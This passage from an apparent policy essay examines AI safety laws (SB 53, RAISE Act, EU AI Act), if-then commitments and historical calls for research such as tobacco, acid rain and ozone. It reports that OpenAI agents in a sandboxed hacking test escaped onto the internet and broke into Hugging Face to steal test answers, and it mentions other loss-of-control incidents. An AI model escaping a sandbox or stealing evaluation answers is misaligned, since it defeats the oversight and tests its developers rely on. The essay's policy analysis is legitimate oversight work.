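| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

Two of these scores were too generous. All four of Canada's partial marks came from a bill that had died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament suspended. Brazil's score relied on a bill that only its Senate had passed. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. The largest change since then has been in the United States, where three states have passed laws covering incident reporting and several of the documentation goals. Congress still has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

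The scorecard also counts rules rather than the evidence they produce. Britain met only one goal, the institute, but that was enough to produce AISI's hacking tests. A country could meet most of the other 14 goals and still receive files that nobody reads.

### What the new laws collect

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state gains some power to check. The report's sympathy for the law is unsurprising, since its writers include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the study on which California based the law.

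Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, according to the law firm O'Melveny. They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their models internally. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million. But the law sets no standard for the quality of these disclosures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that developers only have to say whether and how they manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

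Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts these reports and internal risk assessments from public records requests. According to ObjectSecurity, a software security company, the office reports to the governor and the legislature, and the public will get anonymized annual summaries from 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but an independent researcher could wait a year to learn of an incident and still not know which company had it.

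New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. New York will require safety frameworks and give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law does not require these audits.

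The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The European Commission could impose fines from August 2026. The delay it proposed in November 2025 applied only to the rules for high-risk uses, not to these duties.

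| Law | Main evidence | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks and model reports | The public | Since January 2026 |
| SB 53 | Incident reports and internal risk assessments | State officials; the public gets summaries of incidents | Since January 2026; summaries from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | The public sees the frameworks, the state the incidents | From January 2027 |
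| SB 315 | Incident reports and independent audits | Mainly the state | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Documentation, tests and incident reports | Mainly the European AI Office | Since August 2025 |

### The hack that nobody had to report

The first large test of SB 53 came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. It ran them in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. Agents built on these models found a previously unknown software flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the hacking test. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible.

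A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident by the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

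It was debatable whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and even harder to show that stealing test answers had made a catastrophe materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the details of an incident to judge such questions, but the law doesn't require a report until the questions have been answered. They propose that companies report anything likely to change officials' view of the risks, including surprising abilities and security failures, before anyone is hurt. Reports under current laws can also contain little more than a date and a short summary.

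Much of what the public knows therefore came from OpenAI's decisions to publish an account and to let two groups investigate: METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

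Older laws brought out more evidence. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

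No court has tested these figures yet. If they are roughly right, an investigator with a subpoena found out about three times as much as the public knew, and the state would have learned little of it from SB 53's incident reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. One badly drawn definition caused this failure, and a wider one would probably have covered the hack, but the case also shows that a state can pass a reporting law and still not receive reports.

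### Are such rules cheap?

Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that their 15 goals would burden developers. They say that process rules burden developers far less than bans do, and that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. This is a good answer for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which assess their models anyway. It applies less to smaller companies, though SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large developers.

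Besides creating paperwork, disclosure rules can also expose information that competitors can use. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block a different California law, which makes developers disclose what data they train on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI has an obvious interest in saying this, but the complaint isn't absurd, because information that competitors can use is worth much more than the staff time needed to write it down. Sending reports to officials in confidence avoids most of this loss, but it also avoids most of the public scrutiny.

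Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose a safety test costs a company 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a fault, and that finding the fault early saves 10. The test is worth running because it saves 2 on average. If the company must then report the fault, and expects to lose 8 in lawsuits and bad publicity, the average saving falls to 0.4. The test is no longer worth running, so the rule would reduce the evidence. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger and suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid a report by testing less. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some of their reports.

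Lawmakers can make a rule cheaper by weakening it, but a weaker rule produces less evidence. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees it protects. Whistleblowers can reveal what a company left out of its files, so this was a poor place to weaken the law. On the whole, the claim that process rules cost little holds up when they are compared with a ban. The claim that they cost almost nothing is weaker, and the cheapest versions may not produce much evidence.

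### The slippery slope

Developers also fear that information from process rules will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues concede that this can happen and can harm industry. But they point out that it would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. They think it would be strange to protect a democratic society from knowledge of the products it uses.

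California has since moved in the direction that developers feared. In September 2026, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting proposals came out in November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Under them, the state would set basic safety standards, require independent testing during training and after release, and be able to order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The proposed rules are partly substantive, and they came within a year of SB 53 taking effect.

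The people who predicted a slippery slope were right that California was heading toward tougher AI law, but less right about the cause. The governor's office cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments, and the best known of these came to light outside SB 53's reporting system. The office's advisers included Alondra Nelson, who had signed the academics' 2024 manifesto. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now also wants a tougher state law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

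The proposals do give developers a reason to disclose less in future, since they have now seen how quickly disclosures can lead to restrictions. This problem will be worst for governments that rely on voluntary disclosure, which is a reason to make the reports compulsory and give someone the power to check them.

### How to write an if-then commitment

A report doesn't determine what anyone will do about it. The town council in the opening example could still ignore a bad water test, and the Nierenberg committee named no finding that would end the wait. An if-then commitment fills this gap with a promise, made in advance, to take a specific action if specific evidence appears.

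Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments for AI in 2023, works through an example in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. If a model can do this, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions must not release or even keep the model.

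The evidence is the hardest part to specify. The ideal experiment would give novices a model and basic equipment, tell them to make a biological weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so researchers use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, which is slow and expensive, or turn the questions novices ask a human expert into a test for models. Most often they ask the model questions about biology. A model that fails this last test is probably safe, but passing doesn't show that it is dangerous, because the test is much easier than making a weapon.

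Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the promise takes effect when a model gets close to the threshold. The faster models improve, the larger the buffer must be. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, and safeguards take six months to build, the promise has to take effect when a model has only about 40% of the dangerous level of ability.

Anthropic's 2024 policy had all three parts. The evidence came from tests, starting with tests related to biological weapons. The threshold was a model's ability to "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe. The action was to protect the model against theft by criminals and terrorists and to block misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause if these safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI graded its models' risk from low to critical. It promised not to release a model that still scored above medium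 with safeguards in place, and not to continue developing one that still scored critical. Google DeepMind also set thresholds, but decided case by case which safeguards would follow.

### A test of sincerity

If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about the danger because they offer protection soon if dangerous models arrive soon, and require little beyond the cost of testing if such models never come. The newsletter Transformer therefore argued in 2024 that anyone committed to evidence-based regulation should offer concrete triggers, and that readers should wonder whether those who refused wanted to prevent any regulation at all. The academics' manifesto had partly met this standard by calling for a blueprint of policy responses, but it didn't write one.

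The argument for promising in advance to act on a trigger is strong when the trigger rarely gives false alarms. Suppose the promised action would cost 100, and a skeptic thinks there is a 2% chance that a dangerous ability will ever appear. If the trigger is perfectly accurate, the promise has an expected cost of 2, and it is hard to see an honest reason to refuse. But if the test also flags one harmless model in ten, the expected cost rises to about 12, of which about 10 comes from false alarms. An honest skeptic could refuse that promise and still accept one with a more accurate trigger, so it is fairer to ask people who call for evidence to name a trigger they would accept than to ask them to agree to someone else's.

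Even supporters find it difficult to name a trigger. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes work at METR on the conditional red lines that companies set for themselves and on the problems of setting them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky, an advocate of such commitments, proposed six abilities that might warrant them and called the list only a sketch.

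*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what promise people might have written in 2020. One plausible trigger was an AI that seemed to deceive its makers or pretended to share their aims. The post argues that models have now met or nearly met such triggers and that companies should pause, as they would have promised. This is a fair warning that people easily get used to things that once alarmed them, but it could equally mean that the 2020 triggers would have been badly chosen, since the first models to meet them did little damage. If the promise had been written down in 2020, someone would at least have had to argue in public about whether its triggers still justified a pause.

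### What became of the promises

Companies have kept some of these commitments, including the precautions that several took against biological weapons in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra after warning about the model's hacking ability in August 2026, and waited until it had stronger security controls. The trigger had an effect even though it was expensive for the company. But the pause was partial and short, and OpenAI had released Astra models by mid-September.

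Vague wording has also led to a dispute over OpenAI's framework, which called for special safeguards to stop models with high hacking ability from deceiving people or hiding what they could do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released a coding model above that threshold without those safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework. In September the group said that OpenAI had also failed to publish promised risk assessments for the Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so such disputes are now legal questions. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it also encourages them to promise less.

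A capability test also becomes uninformative once every new model passes it, because it can no longer show that any of them is safe. A commitment that depends on the test therefore needs a rule for what happens next. Requiring the developer to assume that the model has crossed the threshold, as companies did for biological weapons in 2025, leads to caution, while letting the developer carry on until a better test exists leads to delay. AISI's hardest hacking range became too easy in less than a year, so this rule may matter sooner than the threshold itself.

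Finally, a company can rewrite a promise it made to itself. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever safeguards weren't ready, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the world might end up less safe. A country that cuts emissions alone faces the same problem. The argument is serious, but competition was just as predictable when the companies made the promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, warned in 2026 that many of them were quietly walking back their commitments, KQED reported.

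SB 53 makes such retreats harder to hide. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change. Transformer preferred this arrangement in 2024, with governments enforcing companies' promises but letting the companies decide what to promise, because it thought officials didn't yet know which abilities to look for or how to test for them. California's November proposals would have the state write the basic standards. Companies could no longer change those standards on their own, but officials would have to know enough to set the thresholds.

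## How to tell prudent waiting from obstruction

Some companies have publicly called for more research while privately describing it as a way to delay. Their motive is clear where their internal documents have become public. In most other cases, people have to judge a call for research by what its advocates propose and do.

### The cigarette companies

On 15 December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for their industry's survival, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John Hill, of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it. They founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). Tobacco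 Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* notes that Hill's firm ran it from one floor below its own offices.

In January 1954 the companies announced the committee in more than 400 newspapers. TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. It also pledged the companies' support for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health", with advice from scientists who had no stake in the industry.

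A reader in 1954 could easily have taken this for prudence. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, the federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that scientists reached no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies had recognized the growing evidence internally while falsely denying it in public. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link.

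Later memos describe the strategy openly. In 1969, someone at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a marketing document that SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes. In *The Roper Proposal*, Fred Panzer (1972) told the head of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, that the companies had followed "a holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. This included creating doubt about the health charge without denying it, and encouraging objective research as the only way to settle the matter.

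Panzer thought this was no longer enough and wanted to offer the public other explanations for smokers' illnesses, such as heredity or air pollution. He proposed a pilot study, whose results the industry would present to politicians and universities "if favorable".

The memo is about as close as anyone will get to proof that a call for more research was a tactic, because Panzer listed it as one. It doesn't show that all the research was worthless, or what each executive believed in 1953. *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005) records the defense's claim that the companies' position on causation in the 1960s had been reasonable. Kessler rejected that claim, and an appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

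### The petroleum plan of 1998

Four months after governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) set out how to turn Americans against it. Joe Walker worked for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby in Washington. The team behind his draft included people from Exxon, Chevron and the George C. Marshall Institute. They wrote that they would achieve victory when average citizens and the media recognized the uncertainties in climate science.

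The team wanted $600,000 for a media campaign and $5 million for a data center as an alternative to the IPCC. It would track its progress with measures that did not depend on what scientists found: opinion polls, the share of news articles that questioned climate science, and the number of teachers and students it reached.

Walker's team considered the economic objections to the protocol valid, but worried that relying on them alone made the United States look selfish. They thought raising scientific doubt would put the country in "a stronger moral position". Because they already opposed the protocol on economic grounds, answering the scientific questions might not have changed their minds.

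Walker's plan was an unfunded draft. His team claimed that most true climate scientists agreed with them, and they may have believed it, so the draft proves that they planned to spread doubt but not that they thought the doubt was unfounded. It is also more about publicity than research. Exxon's earlier papers come closer to a call for more research. In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Geoffrey Supran quoted a strategy from 1988 and 1989 to "extend the science" and emphasize its uncertainty.

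### Why most cases lack such proof

Someone leaked Walker's plan to The New York Times, according to AP's *Climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats*. The tobacco papers took much longer to come out. Merrell Williams, who worked for one of Brown & Williamson's law firms, stole some of them, and they eventually reached Congress and the internet, as PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes. Lawsuits forced the release of many more, and the UCSF Library now holds 14 million documents. Most of this happened in the 1990s, some forty years after the Plaza Hotel meeting.

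A legislator who has to vote this year can't wait for internal documents to be leaked or subpoenaed. The absence of incriminating documents also proves little, since careful obstructors leave no more of them than honest people do. And documents can't reveal a plan in cases of obstruction by effect, where nobody intends the delay.

### Research on delay tactics

In *SCAMming environmental policy*, the sociologist William Freudenburg explained why demanding scientific certainty works as a delaying tactic. Most studies end in "maybe", so an industry that can make regulators wait for a definite answer may avoid a rule for decades, even without winning them over. In *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* (2008), Freudenburg, Robert Gramling and Debra Davidson looked at well-documented controversies and suggested that the tactic was more widespread than people had recognized, though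 they called their survey exploratory.

Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, as saying that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green knew the tactic from working in the industry, but "always" is too strong. Requiring stronger proof would have helped the women who lost access to Bendectin because of a false alarm.

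Most of this research starts from harms that turned out to be real. *The science of spin*, for example, cites asbestos, opioids and brain injuries in American football. Researchers would also have to study false alarms to learn how often a call for more research is a stalling tactic. Some terms are also used loosely. *Controversy Over Uncertainty* (2010) traces one scholar's use of "manufactured controversy" to a cited essay in which the phrase never appears.

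In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) described twelve arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it. They drew the list from their own expertise, then refined it using news reports and testimony to legislators. The arguments shift responsibility to others, promote weak solutions, stress the costs of action, or claim that it is too late.

"Discourses of Climate Delay" lists twelve arguments used to delay climate action. A call for more research is not one of them, but several describe President George W. Bush's climate policy better than the word "uncertainty" does. He pointed to China, relied on future technology and preferred voluntary measures, so someone who looked only for scientific doubt would have missed most of his case.

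Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments often contain some truth and that people may make them in good faith. Their critics replied that the same sentence about future technology has a different meaning when it comes from an oil exporter than when it comes from a country that is replacing its power stations. The label "delay" can also discredit a fair concern, such as how a fuel tax would affect poor households.

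People who want action can cause delay too. Stern (2020) warned in *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* that insisting on a complete transformation of society may crowd out smaller steps that are possible now. Because greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, an early cut is worth more than a late one of the same size.

### Seven questions to ask

Nobody needs to know a caller's motives to answer the following questions.

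1. Would the answer change the decision? People who ask for research should be able to describe a result that would make them support the measure.
2. Will the answer come before the harm is locked in? The time that research takes has to be added to the time it takes to pass a law and change an industry.
3. Is someone paying for the research, and does it address the question? In a 1989 survey, only about one in six of the scientists whom the tobacco committee's successor funded said their work concerned smoking and health.
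4. Has anyone said in advance what finding would trigger action?
5. Is the evidentiary standard steady, and does it also apply to claimed benefits?
6. Are there safeguards in the meantime? They have to reduce the harm. A 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company showed that cigarette makers knew their voluntary marketing codes didn't work, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*.
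7. Who bears the cost of waiting? If it falls on other people, the caller has less reason to want the research finished.

Naming a trigger for action is better evidence of good faith than failing to name one is of bad faith, because many honest people never think to do it. Suppose half of honest skeptics would name a trigger but only one staller in ten would. Someone who initially thought a caller was equally likely to be either should put the chance of stalling at about 17% if the caller names a trigger and 64% if not.

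A change in the standard of evidence is easiest to see when someone proposes a numerical rule. *The Science for Profit Model* reports that tobacco companies wanted regulators to ignore any study that found less than a doubling of disease risk. Secondhand smoke raises the risk of heart disease by about 30%, so the rule would have excluded studies that found this increase. Epidemiologists have reason to distrust small increases, because other differences between people can produce them. But if 100 in every 1,000 people would die of heart disease anyway, a 30% increase means 30 more deaths. The rule doesn't test the evidence, because it would ignore those deaths however good the studies were.

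Freudenburg gives an example of two US agencies responding to doubt in opposite ways. On 21 December 2004, a task force advised against letting Americans import medicines from Canada because it couldn't be sure they would be safe. The next day, the Forest Service dropped some environmental protections because it couldn't be sure that logging would do harm. Different laws may explain part of the contrast, so it is fairer to compare two judgments made by the same person.

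A call for more research that fails these questions isn't prudent waiting. It is obstruction only if the measure it blocks is justified, since a poor argument for delay sometimes stops a bad law.

### Acid rain

The Energy Security Act of 1980, which ordered the Nierenberg report, also created a ten-year research program on acid rain. Coal-fired power plants release sulfur dioxide, which forms sulfuric acid in the air and can fall in rain hundreds of miles away. The acid kills fish in lakes with little natural capacity to neutralize it. Canada blamed American power plants for much of its acid rain damage.

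The National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program spent more than $500 million studying acid rain. During that research, the Reagan administration opposed new emission limits, saying too little was known. Members of Congress introduced dozens of acid rain bills in the 1980s, but none became law before 1990.

Other scientists reached conclusions much sooner. In 1981 a National Research Council committee judged the damage from acid rain disturbing enough to justify tightening emissions limits promptly. Skeptics replied that cutting emissions might not reduce acid rain by much. In 1983 a second committee found that, across eastern North America, cutting emissions would reduce acid rain roughly in proportion.

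The same year that William Nierenberg's carbon dioxide committee advised against near-term changes in energy policy, a White House panel he also led recommended starting with the most cost-effective cuts to sulfur emissions, although the science was incomplete. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway wrote in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that Nierenberg and the White House then altered the panel's summary to weaken its advice. Whoever was responsible for the final wording, the panel had supported early cuts, so Nierenberg did not oppose early action in every case.

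In 1987 the research program published an interim assessment whose summary played down the damage. Critics objected that the assessment counted a lake as acidic only when its acidity was well past the point where many fish die. The director, Lawrence Kulp, soon resigned. His successor was James Mahoney, who later ran George W. Bush's climate program.

The wait ended because of politics. President George H. W. Bush had promised to act, and in 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, a state with damaged lakes, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Bush signed the law in November 1990, and the program's final assessment came out the following year. The researchers had found that about 4% of the lakes in the regions they surveyed were acidic and that most forests were healthy. The damage was milder than many people had feared, so a legislator who waited for the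 final results might have become less willing to act.

Waiting had some advantages. Early bills would have forced particular power plants to install expensive equipment. By 1990 economists had persuaded Congress to let companies trade emission permits, and railroads could deliver low-sulfur western coal more cheaply. The emission cuts cost far less than industry or the government had forecast.

But in ten years of research on lakes and forests, the program had barely studied the largest benefit of cutting sulfur dioxide, which was to human health. Sulfur dioxide also forms fine particles that damage the lungs and heart, and in 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues linked such particles to early deaths in six American cities. In 2005 Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated that by 2010 the law would bring benefits of more than $100 billion a year, mostly to health, and cost about $3 billion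 a year.

The program was well funded and had an end date, which most calls for research lack. But nobody had said what result would lead to limits, and the people harmed by the delay lived downwind, some of them in another country. Before 1983, waiting was defensible. After that, the available evidence justified moderate cuts, and seven more years of delay was obstruction, at least in effect.

### The ozone layer

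Governments decided on ozone faster than on climate, and with less knowledge. After the 1974 warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), DuPont, the largest manufacturer, promised in an advertisement to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. This was an if-then commitment, and DuPont itself would judge whether the condition had been met. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but DuPont largely gave up its search for substitutes around 1980 as estimates of the danger fell.

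In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Nobody yet knew its cause; some scientists suspected chlorine from CFCs, while others proposed unusual winds or solar activity.

On 16 September 1987, with this dispute unresolved, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments into the ozone hole announced that ozone was disappearing where a reactive form of chlorine was most abundant. This was the most important measurement, and the need to wait for it might have been used as a reason to delay the agreement.

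The protocol also required scientists to review the evidence at least every four years, so that governments could adjust the limits. In March 1988 DuPont told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and nine days after the report DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date up to 1996.

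The protocol does well on nearly all seven questions. Research continued on a fixed schedule, governments changed the limits in response to the results, and the first cuts protected people in the meantime. The protocol is weakest on what would trigger new limits. Although governments did tighten the rules, they had promised to review the evidence without saying which finding would lead to which limit.

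Ozone depletion was also an easier problem to solve than carbon dioxide emissions. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes were feasible once there was a market for them. Cheap measures need less evidence to justify them, so the protocol doesn't show that governments should have cut fossil fuel use equally fast. The protocol also had a harmful side effect that few people had anticipated, because many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down too.

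### Four calls for research, graded

The table applies the seven questions to the four main calls for research from the climate and AI debates. "The academics" are the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 manifesto on evidence-based AI policy.

| Question | 1983 Nierenberg report | 2002 climate program | 2024 veto of SB 1047 | The academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the answer change the decision? | Partly: costs and other countries' emissions also mattered | Mostly no: Bush objected to cost and to China's exemption | Partly: Newsom objected mainly to the bill's design | Yes: they wanted to match findings to policies |
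| Will it come in time? | Yes on whether the world was warming; no on climate sensitivity | Partly: some answers by 2006, but little on climate sensitivity | Yes: the study took nine months | Unclear: they set no dates |
| Is the research paid for? | Partly: the committee asked for more, but the White House tried to cut it | Yes: about $1.7 billion a year | Partly: Newsom commissioned a review, not new experiments | Partly: they asked governments to invest but named no sum |
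| Is there a trigger? | No | No | No | Partly: they proposed a blueprint but didn't write it |
| Is the standard steady? | No: the committee never estimated the cost of the cuts it rejected | No: officials added doubt to the reports | No: Newsom gave no comparable analysis for his claim about small models | Mostly: they asked for more evidence only for highly committal policy |
| Are there safeguards? | Few: mainly research on other fuels | Weak: a voluntary target close to the forecast | Few binding rules for frontier models until 2026 | Yes: transparency and early warning |
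| Who bears the cost of waiting? | Later generations, many of them in poor countries | Later generations, many of them in poor countries | The public, if the danger is real | The public, while some of the authors' companies might gain |

Adding up the grades would be a mistake, because funding can't make up for the lack of any finding that would have led to a limit. The 2002 program lacked one, though it was by far the best funded of the four. The academics' call has the best record because they recommended action alongside research. Its main weakness is that others could quote it to justify waiting indefinitely.

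The 1983 committee made a defensible case for waiting a few years, since even the EPA could suggest no practical alternative. But the committee set no date or trigger for ending the wait, so the same advice could be repeated long after it had stopped being reasonable.

By 2002 there was much less excuse for waiting. Greenhouse gases had clearly begun to warm the planet, and several economic models supported at least modest early cuts in emissions. The research program became obstruction in effect when the administration used it in place of even a modest limit. Philip Cooney's edits suggest that some officials also intended the delay.

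Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is harder to classify because people still disagree about whether the bill was justified. If its ban on releasing dangerous models was premature, stopping it was not obstruction. The bill's reporting requirements were easier to defend. The veto delayed similar rules by only about a year, and the study Newsom ordered helped end that delay.

### Waiting until AI is shown to be safe

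Some critics of AI companies also want a decision to wait for science. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people soon signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

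Unlike the first three calls in the table, the statement names a condition for ending the wait, but that condition is almost as vague as DuPont's promise. The statement doesn't define a broad consensus, specify who would judge it, or describe a test that a safe system would pass. Someone determined to keep the ban could always point to a few dissenting scientists, much as Walker's team planned to do with climate science. Research also can't establish public support in advance. A signer who opposes superintelligence for religious reasons, for example, might reject it however safe it was.

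It is also unclear whether research could settle the safety question while a ban is in force. Researchers could still test weaker models and study methods of control, but some dangers may appear only in the system that the ban forbids. If so, the condition for lifting the ban could never be met, and a temporary ban would in practice be permanent. The statement would be stronger if it came with a funded research program and a list of results that would count in favor of safety. Drug regulators, for example, keep a new drug off the market until trials show that it is safe enough, but they tell the company beforehand what kind of trial they will accept.

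Signers also ask for less evidence to restrict superintelligence than to allow it. They would restrict it on the basis of forecasts and laboratory tests, but allow it only after a scientific consensus that it is safe. This is reasonable if losing control would be irreversible, because a government can lift a ban but may not be able to undo a disaster. People who demand strong evidence of danger, but accept on much thinner evidence that superintelligence would soon cure cancer, also apply different standards and need to justify them.

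A ban on superintelligence would leave existing AI in use, so people would keep many of AI's benefits while they waited. But if superintelligence could cure diseases, some patients who might have lived would die during the ban, and lifting it later would not help them. Most signers would not suffer that harm themselves, just as most oil companies do not suffer the harm from a warmer climate. And if other countries ignored the ban, the countries that obeyed it would suffer these losses without protecting anyone.

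The demand does better than Bush's program, because its supporters say what they are waiting for. But they have not shown that this condition can be measured, and until they do, the demand is closer to a permanent ban than to prudent waiting. A permanent ban might still be right, but its supporters would have to argue for it directly.

### Does it matter who is asking?

Defenders of industry object that judging a call for research by its source is a fallacy, because a real flaw in a climate model is still a flaw when an oil company points it out. The same objection applies to tobacco companies, which attacked government witnesses for belonging to "the public health community". Kessler criticized that tactic in a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*.

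But many calls for research ask people to take something on trust. When a company reports that its studies have found no harm, outsiders usually can't see the studies it didn't publish. Suppose a harmful product would still look safe in one small study out of five. A company that ran ten such studies would have an 89% chance of getting at least one reassuring result, and could truthfully publish it. The source matters here because it affects which results people see. Panzer's plan to present a study only "if favorable" would have held back an unfavorable result.

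A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check a claim, but it does not refute the claim. Of the seven questions, only the one about who loses by waiting has an answer that depends on who is calling for more research, and that answer merely shows where to check more carefully. A company that wants people to trust its findings can register each study before starting it and publish every result, including the unfavorable ones.
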